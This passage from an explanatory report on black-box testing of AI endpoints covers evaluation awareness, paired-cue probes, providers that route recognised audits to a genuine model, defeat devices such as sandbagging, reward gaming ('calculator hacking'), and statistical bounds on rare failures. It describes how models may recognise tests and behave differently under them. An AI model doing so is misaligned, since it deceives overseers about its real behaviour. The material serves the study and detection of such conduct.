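Some of this apparent skill may be sensitivity to style. Li and colleagues had six models judge whether ordinary coding sessions, with different models as the assistant, were evaluations. Average scores, where 1 means every answer was "evaluation", were 0.41 for sessions with Claude Opus, 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini. The identity of the assistant explained about 11% of the variation in scores. A benchmark that takes its ordinary conversations from one company's model and its tests from another's would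 partly measure this difference.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI got a much starker result in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, when they had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts in a fresh context. The model labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

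When tests are rare, a 5% error rate can mean that most requests labelled as tests are not tests. If one request in 1,000 were a test, about 98% of the requests that GPT-5.2 labelled as tests would come from ordinary users. A system that behaved better whenever it labelled a request as a test would also behave better on one ordinary request in 20.

These experiments measure how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound, because a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, an assumption they say neither they nor earlier researchers have tested. Asking may also make the model more likely to answer "evaluation". If this raises all scores equally, their order stays the same and so does the AUC, but the AUC will be wrong if scores rise more for ambiguous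 conversations than for obvious tests.

Measuring unprompted recognition usually requires reading the model's written reasoning. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, searched for mentions of testing in scenarios that gave a model a chance to sabotage safety research. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Training can raise such rates. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 as reporting a rise from 20% to 80% over that model's training. These figures can't be used to rank the models because the tests differ.

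An outside tester usually can't repeat these measurements, because providers often withhold the full reasoning. Even the UK institute didn't have it for GPT-5, though it did for the Anthropic models. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, that isn't evidence that the model failed to recognize it. According to Apollo Research work cited by Li and colleagues, models that write no reasoning mention tests in under 1% of cases, but they don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of them.

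Activations give more direct evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it studied distinguish evaluation from deployment internally, at some layers. In other experiments that Li and colleagues review, researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the activations associated with testing. This is good evidence that recognition affects behaviour, but obtaining it requires white-box access.

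### Tests built from real use

If models recognise tests by their format, a tester can start from real user requests. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the model under test write the next reply. The system prompt and earlier turns were those of ordinary use, so the testers did not have to make up a user.

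They compared three measures of recognition for GPT-5.2. "Metagaming" is reasoning about how someone will check or score the reply.

| Measure | Real conversations | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as an evaluation when asked | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

On all three measures, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. On the first, the model labelled at most about 14% of the simulated conversations as evaluations. This lowers r − d in the formula above from about 0.94 for standard tests to less than 0.09. If recognition while answering followed the same pattern, the result would be distorted by less than a tenth of any difference in behaviour.

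This was a favourable case, because GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier assistant turns. When a tester replays one model's conversations with a different model, the style changes partway through. Li and colleagues tried to remove such traces by regenerating up to nine of the last messages. The difference between Claude's transcripts and those of other companies' models remained, however many of these messages they regenerated.

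Outside testers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors had agreed to publication. They used the replies to predict how often three GPT-5-series models would misbehave in real use. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. They also correctly identified which of two models would show less of a given kind of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The experiment did not measure how often the models recognised that they were being tested, so the low recognition rates from private data may not hold for WildChat. Three-year-old conversations could also contain cues that reveal the test, such as outdated news.

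Agents are harder to test realistically because their work depends on files, websites and other tools. Souly and colleagues distinguish cues in the environment, such as fake-looking output from a tool, from cues in the task itself. They started with Petri, an open-source harness in which one model plays both the user and the tools for the model being tested, and rebuilt it to imitate Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code. To do this, they inspected the requests that Claude Code sent from their own computers to Anthropic. An outside tester could do the same if the terms of service permit it.

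They then ran ordinary programming tasks through the imitation and compared the results with their staff's real Claude Code sessions. Most models did worse than chance at telling which was which, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios in the same environment. Better tool output can't hide a strange request. Souly and colleagues argue that this may not matter if real users would make the same request, since it would then arouse the same suspicion in deployment (the case r = d).

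More realistic tests can also lower the rate of bad behaviour. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that measured sabotage by Gemini agents fell almost to zero when Lindner and colleagues made the environments more realistic and pushed the agents less towards misbehaviour. Because they changed both, the result doesn't show how much of the earlier sabotage came from unrealistic environments. The paper's own method, DISH, runs the model inside the real deployment software instead of an imitation.

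A realistic probe has the spelling mistakes, missing details and digressions of real messages, and follows a plausible earlier conversation. Replies to such a probe are harder to score. A program can easily mark the reply to "Can opened headphones be returned? Answer yes or no", but a person or a judge model may be needed to mark the reply to a customer's rambling story about a birthday present.

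### Pairs that differ in one cue

A tester who can't tell whether the system recognizes a test can still check whether a particular cue changes its replies. The harness sends every request in two versions, one of which includes a sign of testing that doesn't affect the right answer. For the shop's assistant, the second version might begin with "Test case 14 of 400". The harness sends the two versions in separate conversations and in random order, then scores both replies.

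Suppose 400 pairs give these results:

| | Right without the line | Wrong without the line |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the line** | 352 | 27 |
| **Wrong with the line** | 9 | 12 |

The assistant was right in 379 cases with the line and 361 without it, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. Only the 36 pairs with different outcomes help show whether this difference is due to chance. If the line had no effect, either version would be equally likely to be the right one in each of these pairs, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 27 to 9 would have a probability of about 0.004 (McNemar's test). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.6 to 7.4 points.

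The result shows that the line affects the reply, but not that it does so by suggesting a test, since any extra line could change a reply. A third version with a neutral line of similar form, such as "Order reference 14/400", helps to separate the two explanations. If the neutral line has the same effect, the assistant is probably just sensitive to wording.

Suppose the 36 pairs split evenly, 18 to 18. The measured difference is zero, but the 95% interval still runs from about −2.9 to 2.9 points, so the test could have missed a modest effect. More pairs would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't help if the two versions are equally recognisable as tests. Let r₁ be the share of requests that the system takes for tests with the line, and r₀ the share without it. By the same reasoning as before, the expected difference between the versions is (r₁ − r₀)(b − a). It is zero if the system behaves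 the same in tests and in ordinary use, if the plain version already looked like a test, or if the system ignored the line. With r₀ = 0.9 and r₁ = 1, a 20-point gap in behaviour would show up as a difference of only 2 points.

A zero average can also hide an improvement on some topics that cancels a decline on others. And the comparison covers only one cue.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes a systematic test that varies five kinds of cue, one kind at a time: the wording and format of the request, metadata such as headers and system prompts, the apparent identity of the user, resemblance to known test sets, and signs of oversight. The tester records how much each changes the system's behaviour. Ferrara expects an ordinary system to show small changes of similar size on all five, and a system that treats tests differently to show a large change on one. The test needs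 only a public endpoint.

Ferrara proposes this method but reports no trial of it. He acknowledges that it would miss a cue of a sixth kind, and that it finds which cue matters without explaining the mechanism. It would also miss a response that requires two cues together. The expected pattern for an ordinary system seems doubtful too. A health assistant should answer a nurse differently from a child, so its developer may have intended a large change in its answers when the user's identity changes, and the tester still has to judge whether the change is justified.

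### What the provider can notice

A probe that looks ordinary to a model may stand out in the provider's logs. Zhu and colleagues, who developed a rank-based test for detecting substituted models, consider a dishonest host that recognises audits and sends them to the genuine model while customers get a cheaper one. Suppose the host diverts 80% of customers' requests to the cheaper model, but recognises 95% of the probes and sends those to the genuine model. Only 4% of the probes then reach the cheaper model, a twentieth of the 80% that would reach it if the host recognised none, so a test of averages would need 400 times as many replies.

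The cheapest methods are the easiest to notice because they send requests that few customers send. B3IT, which relies on ties between tokens, repeatedly sends one-token prompts at a temperature near zero, and log-probability tracking sends the letter "x" every hour.

These oddities also make the methods sensitive. One-token prompts cost so little to send that a harness can search thousands of them for ties between possible first tokens, and one-token replies leave little room for chance variation. An ordinary question about headphones will rarely produce an exact tie between two first words, and its reply may vary in many harmless ways.

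Zhu and colleagues accept this loss of sensitivity. Their test sends many real users' messages once each, so its traffic contains no strange prompts or repeats, and they argue from this design that a provider would struggle to recognise it. Their substitution experiments did not test that claim, because the altered model answered a random share of requests. Some of their messages come from WildChat, which anyone can download, so a careful tester would reword them or collect new ones.

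Spacing probes irregularly over days makes them less noticeable, but it delays the result. If a tester spreads 15 probes over a day and the endpoint changes at noon, the sample mixes replies from before and after the change. A tester who wants to detect changes quickly has to send probes close together.

Repetitive traffic alone doesn't prove that someone is testing, because many customers are programs that may send the same instructions thousands of times a day with a different email or invoice attached. Li and colleagues dropped one of Needham and colleagues' questions because it assumed that real users were always human. A test harness that resembles such a program can be repetitive without being unusual, as long as the task makes sense and the documents vary.

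### Accounts, terms of service and consent

Rules against automation, and the software that enforces them, may stop a test before it produces any results. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to test whether consumer chatbots give different health advice to different people. They created simulated users who varied in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances, and wrote conversations for them based on questionnaires about subjects such as vaccination. The paper describes the obstacles they met but gives no measured rates.

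Terms of service, rate limits and bot-detection software hindered large-scale testing through a browser. Gorijavolu and colleagues cite earlier work on web scraping, which found that courts and lawyers generally treat a breach of such terms as a contract matter. A company may still close the account, block the network address, send a legal demand or sue. The API is easier to test, but it may lack the consumer product's memory, routing and safety filters. A tester may therefore have to choose between a test the provider permits and a test of the product patients use.

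Personalisation made differences hard to interpret. The providers don't disclose whether a reply depends on the user's location, cookies, device, subscription or earlier conversations, and the researchers couldn't always reset a session to a clean state. If two accounts get different advice, the cause may be any of these factors or chance. In a paired comparison, the harness can send both versions from every account, alternating which goes first, so fixed differences between accounts cancel out.

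Memory may still reveal the testing, because an account that has sent 50 probes may carry a record of them into the next conversation. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, models with records of past tests were 2.3 times as likely to mention an evaluation as models without them. Turning memory off removes this cue, but also a feature that customers use. New accounts have no such record, but opening many of them may break the rules and attract the provider's attention.

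The main justification for testing in secret is that a warning would let the provider prepare, much as a restaurant might clean its kitchen before an announced inspection. But secret tests can harm people who never agreed to take part. An invented message about chest pain might reach a human reviewer and take time from a real emergency. Heavy traffic can slow the service for others, and test profiles based on real patients can expose those patients. A tester can reduce these harms by limiting traffic, avoiding scenarios that could trigger a human response, using no identifiable data, and reporting dangerous findings to the provider before publishing them.

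Testers who use real conversations need consent from the people who wrote them, or at least a sound basis for using their words. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from ChatGPT users who allowed their data to be used to improve models, and removed identifiers automatically before the analysis. An outside company that replays its customers' chats through another company's endpoint also shares those chats with that endpoint's provider.

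Gorijavolu and colleagues want providers to adopt safe-harbour policies, promising not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules on privacy, request limits, record-keeping and disclosure. This would remove much of the legal risk, but it could also make the tests easier to recognise, because the provider would know whose traffic to watch if researchers had to register their accounts. As a compromise, the provider could agree to the rules in advance without learning the dates or the accounts, perhaps with an independent body holding the records.

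### The comparison with emissions tests

Ferrara compares a system that behaves differently under test to the Volkswagen diesel cars in the 2015 emissions scandal. Software in the cars detected when they were being tested in a laboratory and adjusted the engine to emit less than it did on the road. Regulators call such software a defeat device. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and the US Environmental Protection Agency later took action.

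Ferrara's definition of a defeat device in AI has three parts. Some property of the input must distinguish tests from ordinary use. The system's behaviour must depend on that property, and this dependence must be undisclosed. The system must also do better on the test's stated criterion than in ordinary use. A filter that openly refuses a harmful request doesn't qualify, nor does a system that is merely worse at unfamiliar questions. Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard depended on the subject of a request, so concealment alone wouldn't make it a defeat device.

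The third part of the definition does not easily fit sandbagging, because a model that hides a dangerous ability scores lower in the test than in use. Ferrara handles this by treating approval for release as the stated criterion, so a low score counts as success. The definition then depends on how the tester describes the test's purpose.

One of Ferrara's main examples is Llama-4 Maverick. In April 2025, Meta entered a model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" on LMArena, a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second. Meta released a different model to the public. Ferrara classifies this as different treatment based on the source of the traffic, but it is closer to a carmaker sending a specially tuned car to the laboratory, because Meta chose which model to submit and no software had to recognise a test. Comparing the two models' replies would have exposed the difference, whether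 the prompts were ordinary or strange.

The comparison with cars also fails on responsibility. Engineers installed Volkswagen's software. Ferrara argues, as a working hypothesis, that a model could acquire similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. In the main experiments he cites, the prompt included information about the model's training, and the results varied considerably with the wording. He also notes that rules written for installed devices would need extending to cover behaviour that nobody installed.

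The biggest difference is that the West Virginia researchers could drive the car on the road, under the conditions that mattered. They also knew what they wanted to measure and had instruments to measure it. A tester with an endpoint can only send more requests, and the model or the provider may identify any of them as a test.

The system or its provider may therefore still recognise a test that was kept secret. The tester can't tell from the replies whether this happened, because a system that recognises a probe and answers as usual sends the same text as one that recognises nothing. Asking the system whether it noticed has the same problem, since it could say no in either case.

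## What a run of passed tests says about failure rates

Suppose the shop's assistant treats probes like any other request. A tester draws 800 customer messages at random, submits each one once, and checks every reply against the shop's policy. One reply verified to contain an invented refund rule refutes the claim that the assistant never invents one. If all 800 replies are right, the claim may still be false, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests has a 92% chance of not appearing in the sample. Passed tests can only support an upper limit on how often the assistant fails.

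### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn request gets a wrong reply. The assistant passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves open at 95% confidence, the tester solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

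p ≈ 3/n.

At any higher failure rate, the assistant would get through all n tests less than one time in 20.

| Passes, no failures | 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound permits, in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 800 | 0.37% | 3,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Getting the bound below one in a million therefore takes about three million passes. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even at a failure rate of one in a million, a service with a million requests a day would produce one harmful reply a day on average.

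One failure among the 800 raises the bound from 0.37% to about 0.6%. A tester who fixes that failure and then reports the other 799 passes as a clean run overstates the result.

### Tests and real use

The bound applies to the distribution the tests came from. It applies to customers' use only if that is the operational distribution, which gives the probability of each request in real use, including the earlier conversation and whatever the tools return. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that when people speak of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that one user's experience of the same program can differ greatly from another's.

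If 2% of the shop's customers write in Portuguese, a random sample of 800 messages includes about 16 in Portuguese. Sixteen passes bound the failure rate for those customers at about 17%. The overall figure of 0.37% still holds for the shop as it is now, but not after it opens a branch in Lisbon and most messages arrive in Portuguese. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the similar case of a self-driving car whose tests rarely included snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter. (Inputs that tests leave out altogether, by design or by habit, are a harder problem, which the next section takes up.)

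Outside testers seldom have a sample of real use, because laboratories usually can't share private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog.

Even the company's own sample of conversations can give misleading failure rates. Williams and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT conversations with a model that OpenAI had not yet released, and their predicted rates of misbehaviour were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, in the categories where the two could be compared. But across all 20 categories, the replay did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. It also predicted only 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking",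 a way of gaming the reward in training, when the rate in real use was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live product, such as tools that behaved differently. Replaying more conversations would not have removed those errors.

### Eight hundred repeats of one prompt

Sending one message 800 times takes less work than collecting 800 different messages. If every reply is right, the failure rate on that message is probably below 0.37%, but the tester has drawn only one message from the operational distribution, and the failure rate on similar messages may be quite different. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

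They also gave five small open models 313 harmful requests to measure how repeating a request affects the results. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

The 74% counts every request that drew at least one bad reply in 10,000, so it isn't the share of replies that were bad. For customers who each ask once, the average failure rate matters, and 800 different messages sent once each do bound it, because every test draws both a message and a reply at random. But an attacker can send the same request thousands of times and keep the one reply that works, and a test with one reply per request gives little warning of that.

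Many test sets fall between these cases. If a tester writes 20 templates and fills each with 40 product names, and the assistant treats all messages from a template alike, there are only 20 independent tests. The bound is then about 14%.

### Updates, repairs and imperfect checkers

If the provider replaces the model after test 500 of 800, only the last 300 passes apply to the current model, and they give an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate. Commercial endpoints change without notice, so a long test should include some check for changes.

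If a reply fails and the shop edits the system prompt until the same message gets a passing reply, the edit may have broken something else. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be another long run without failures.

The person or program checking the replies also has to recognise a failure. If the checker catches only a share d of wrong replies, a clean run bounds p × d, so the bound on p becomes 3/(nd). With a checker that catches 80%, the bound rises from 0.37% to 0.47%, which is tolerable. But d is an average over kinds of failure, and a checker can miss some kinds entirely. If it has an outdated copy of the returns policy, it will pass every reply that repeats the outdated rule, whether the run has 800 tests or three million.

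### Thirty days without a change

The same arithmetic applies to stability over time. Suppose changes at an endpoint arrive at random with a constant rate of λ a day, and the harness detects every one. The probability of seeing none in 30 days is e^(−30λ). Setting this to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 0.1, so a month without a detected change can't rule out, at 95% confidence, an endpoint that changes every ten days on average. Ruling out a rate above one change a year takes three years without a detected change, or longer if detection is imperfect.

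A month without a change is also unsurprising. Hourly monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues suggested about 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, and at that rate an endpoint would go unchanged in 93% of months.

Treating changes as random events makes a run of passed tests look more informative than it is. A provider retires a model on a date it has chosen, or moves to other hardware when a machine fails. An endpoint that has given the same replies for two years may change tomorrow because the provider scheduled the change last week, and the old replies would not reveal this. A published retirement date, or a contract that requires notice, is better evidence about next month than another month of unchanged replies.

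### The lesson from flight software

Engineers faced these limits when testing the computers that fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli worked out what it would take to test such a computer as a black box. A typical requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. At that rate, a single computer would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing ten thousand computers together would reduce this to about 114 years.

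Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined reliability growth models, a popular shortcut that extrapolates the trend in a program's failure rate as developers find and fix bugs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. A line through the logarithms of these figures predicted that developers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the requirement. Finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years of testing, because the common bugs show up early and each remaining bug takes longer to find than the one before.

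Nobody holds a shopping assistant to that standard, and an endpoint is easier to test in one respect, because a harness can send many requests at once. At 100 a second, three million requests take a little over eight hours. Judging the replies by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take 25,000 hours, so in practice a program does it, and its mistakes limit how far the result can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, described the same shift, looking back after 20 years. Cheap computing had made very long test runs feasible, and the doubt had moved to whether the harness and the checker could be trusted. They also complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available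 about it.

### What prior evidence can add

The zero-failure bound ignores everything the tester knew beforehand. Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the results. For software that has run for a time t₀ without failing, Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the probability that it will run for a further time t as

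((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ,

where a and b describe the prior. An observer who knows nothing has a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, such an observer should expect an even chance of another 1,000.

With a = 1, the software has an even chance of surviving for b + t₀ hours, where b comes from the prior and t₀ is the number of hours tested without a failure. If the target is a million hours and the tester can test for only 1,000, b has to be 999,000. The tester would have to believe before testing that the software has an even chance of surviving 999,000 hours, which is almost as long as the target.

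A prior that strong is hard to justify, though a developer's record is one possible source. If all n of its earlier products met a requirement, and the observer knew nothing else about the developer, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, or about an 8% chance of failure. Even this result depends on the new product resembling the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure resemblance between programs. The assumption looks even weaker for a new language model whose developer has changed the training.

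Prior evidence helps more when the reliability target is modest. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a cautious way to use it. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior distribution consistent with them, and reports the worst result.

Take the claim that the assistant shows a customer someone else's order in at most one request in 1,000. Suppose ordinary code enforces the rule, and a review of that code justifies 90% confidence that it never fails. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of belief sits just above one in 1,000, where failures are hardest to notice. After n passes, confidence in the claim is

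0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

The Bayesian calculation reaches 95% after about 750 passes, whereas the zero-failure bound needs 3,000. The Bayesian figure is a degree of belief in the claim, while the other 95% is based on how often a bad system would pass every test. The Bayesian calculation needs fewer tests entirely because of the code review, which a tester with only an endpoint can't do. Even a review wouldn't justify much belief that the system is perfect where the rule depends on a language model choosing the right words.

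An assessor can also allow for possible dependence between tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds conditions under which doing so leaves the assessor almost as confident as assuming independence would. But *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when the prior evidence is weak, further passes can lower a cautious assessor's confidence.

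A long run of passed tests can make a tester less confident that a system rarely fails. Suppose a tester is 90% sure that an endpoint fails once in 2,000 requests, independently each time. The alternative is that one server in 100 always fails, and that all the tester's requests go to the same server. Under the alternative, the chance of a clean run is 99%, however long it lasts. For the better system, it is 67% after 800 tests and 0.7% after 10,000. A clean run of 800 therefore lowers the tester's confidence in the better system from 90% to 86%, and a clean run of 10,000 lowers it to 6%. The longer run suggests that the tests aren't reaching the faulty server.

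### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The methods so far treat every pass alike, but some passes are closer to failure than others. A request that produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries is more worrying than one that does so once in a billion, even if both pass a single test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment.

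They begin by measuring each request's elicitation probability p, the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert this to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, the method assumes that at the top of the range

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

which is a straight line. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst request in 10,000 or 100,000.

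A simplified case uses two points instead of ten. Among 1,000 requests, the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest, which represents the worst request in 100, is 10⁻⁶. Going from the worst in 100 to the worst in 1,000 therefore multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold step multiplies it by two-thirds again, so the worst request in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

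Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this forecasting method on Claude models from 2024, using generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

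For most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues read probabilities directly from the model, which requires grey-box access. An outside tester has to estimate each probability from repeated replies. They tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests, and the forecasts remained accurate. A well-funded tester could collect that many replies, but 100 replies per request are too few to distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁴ from one of 10⁻⁶.

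The forecast depends on the straight line continuing beyond the data, and on test requests coming from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues checked the forecast over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking further would have required millions or billions of requests. They did not study what happens when the distribution shifts.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, gave the method a harder test, using real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

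Part of their explanation is that a test set can lack a whole kind of request. If one prompt in 100 million is of a dangerous kind, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion real ones will include about a hundred. The ten highest test scores then come only from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted through them gives the wrong forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its worst scores fall on the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. Only someone who can train the model can use this remedy, and they haven't tried it on any model above 8 billion parameters.

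Other methods make rare failures more common during the test and then correct the estimate. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to produce an unsafe version, sample replies from it, and give each reply less weight the more the alteration raised its probability. A failure that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but altering activations requires white-box access.

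*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, which estimates the probability of extreme replies and needs access only to the replies. It sends a batch of prompts, keeps the fraction with the most extreme replies, generates variations on those prompts, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth each time, and after two rounds a fifth of the prompts reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 requests to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce wastefully long replies.

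RareTrap assembles its prompts randomly from another model's vocabulary so that the probabilities are well defined. Customers wouldn't send such prompts, so Eshra and colleagues offer the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

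## Why different systems can give identical test results

The zero-failure bound covers requests drawn from the same source as the tests, and forecasts that go further rely on the assumption that failures follow a trend. Without some such assumption, two systems can match on every test and still behave differently on other requests. The mathematician Edward Moore proved this for simple computing machines in 1956.

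### Moore's thought experiments

Moore studied finite-state machines, which are always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state has an output, and each input moves the machine to its next state according to a fixed rule. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and open. A coin opens it, and a person walking through locks it again. Moore imagined an experimenter who can press a machine's buttons and record its outputs but can't open the case. A tester at an endpoint is in roughly the same position.

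By Moore's theorem, as quoted in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012), for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same outputs, though a further experiment could tell the two apart. This holds even if the experiment uses several copies of the machine.

A different machine that gives the same test results is easy to build. If the experiment used 800 inputs, the second machine can be a copy of the original that also counts its inputs and gives a wrong output at the 801st. It needs more states than the original to keep count. Similarly, an assistant that has answered 800 messages correctly might invent a refund rule in reply to the next one. Sending message 801 rules out only a system that fails at that message, since another could fail at message 802.

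Observations can therefore show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. Fields also concludes that no finite record can prove that all the observations came from the same system. A router that switches models after 10,000 requests looks from outside like a single machine with more states. Fields, who writes about physics, adds that scientists can still build models from their observations and test them. Moore's theorem only rules out assuming that such a model is complete.

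Moore's own remark was about a "completely unknown machine". A tester who knows something about the machine beforehand can do better.

### The combination lock

A lock has ten digit keys, a reset key and a light that turns from red to green after six correct digits in a row. It has seven states, one for each number of correct digits so far, from zero to six. A dummy lock has only one state, and its light is always red. To test each one, the tester presses reset, enters six digits and watches the light. The two give the same result for all but one of the million possible sequences.

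A red light doesn't show how many digits were correct. If all one million combinations are equally likely, a tester who tries them in order needs 950,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding the right one. Picking combinations at random, with repeats, takes about three million attempts for the same chance.

Suppose the tester tries all million six-digit sequences and the light stays red. That rules out a six-digit combination, but a lock with a seven-digit combination would have given the same results. The tester can conclude that the light never turns green only if they know the machine has at most seven states. The shortest route to any state never visits the same state twice, so in a seven-state machine it takes at most six key presses, and the million sequences cover every such route. Each additional state multiplies the number of sequences needed by ten, because there are ten digit keys,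 so an eight-state machine would require ten million.

### Complete test suites

Most testers have a specification to compare the machine with, and this makes the task easier. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 published methods for building a complete test suite, a finite set of tests that only a correct machine can pass. The tester starts with a full diagram of the intended machine, which has n states, and assumes that the real one has at most m. Every test begins with a reset and then joins three pieces:

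1. a route to one of the intended machine's states, followed by one more input, so that the suite as a whole tries every input in every state;
2. any series of up to m − n further inputs;
3. a short sequence from a set that can tell any two of the intended states apart.

If a deterministic machine with at most m states gives the right outputs on every test in the suite, it will give the right outputs for every input sequence, however long. The middle piece of each test is needed because the extra states may hide a fault up to m − n steps beyond anything in the diagram. With p possible inputs, this piece multiplies the number of tests by about p for each extra state, so three extra states and ten inputs make the suite about 1,000 times as large.

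Without the bound m, the suite proves nothing about larger machines, and Moore's theorem guarantees that some larger machine passes it and is wrong.

Resets can also hide faults. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine* notes that finding a fault in an extra state may take a long test sequence, and that resets split a test into shorter pieces. A harness that starts every probe in a new conversation resets the assistant each time. This keeps the probes independent, but probes shorter than forty turns will miss a fault that appears only on the fortieth turn.

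An AI system also has a bound in principle, because a model accepts a limited amount of text and its computers have limited memory. But the bound is far too large to use. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token messages. Nobody has a full diagram of the intended behaviour either. Replies also vary by chance, so testers would need to repeat each test.

### A trigger that tests rarely reach

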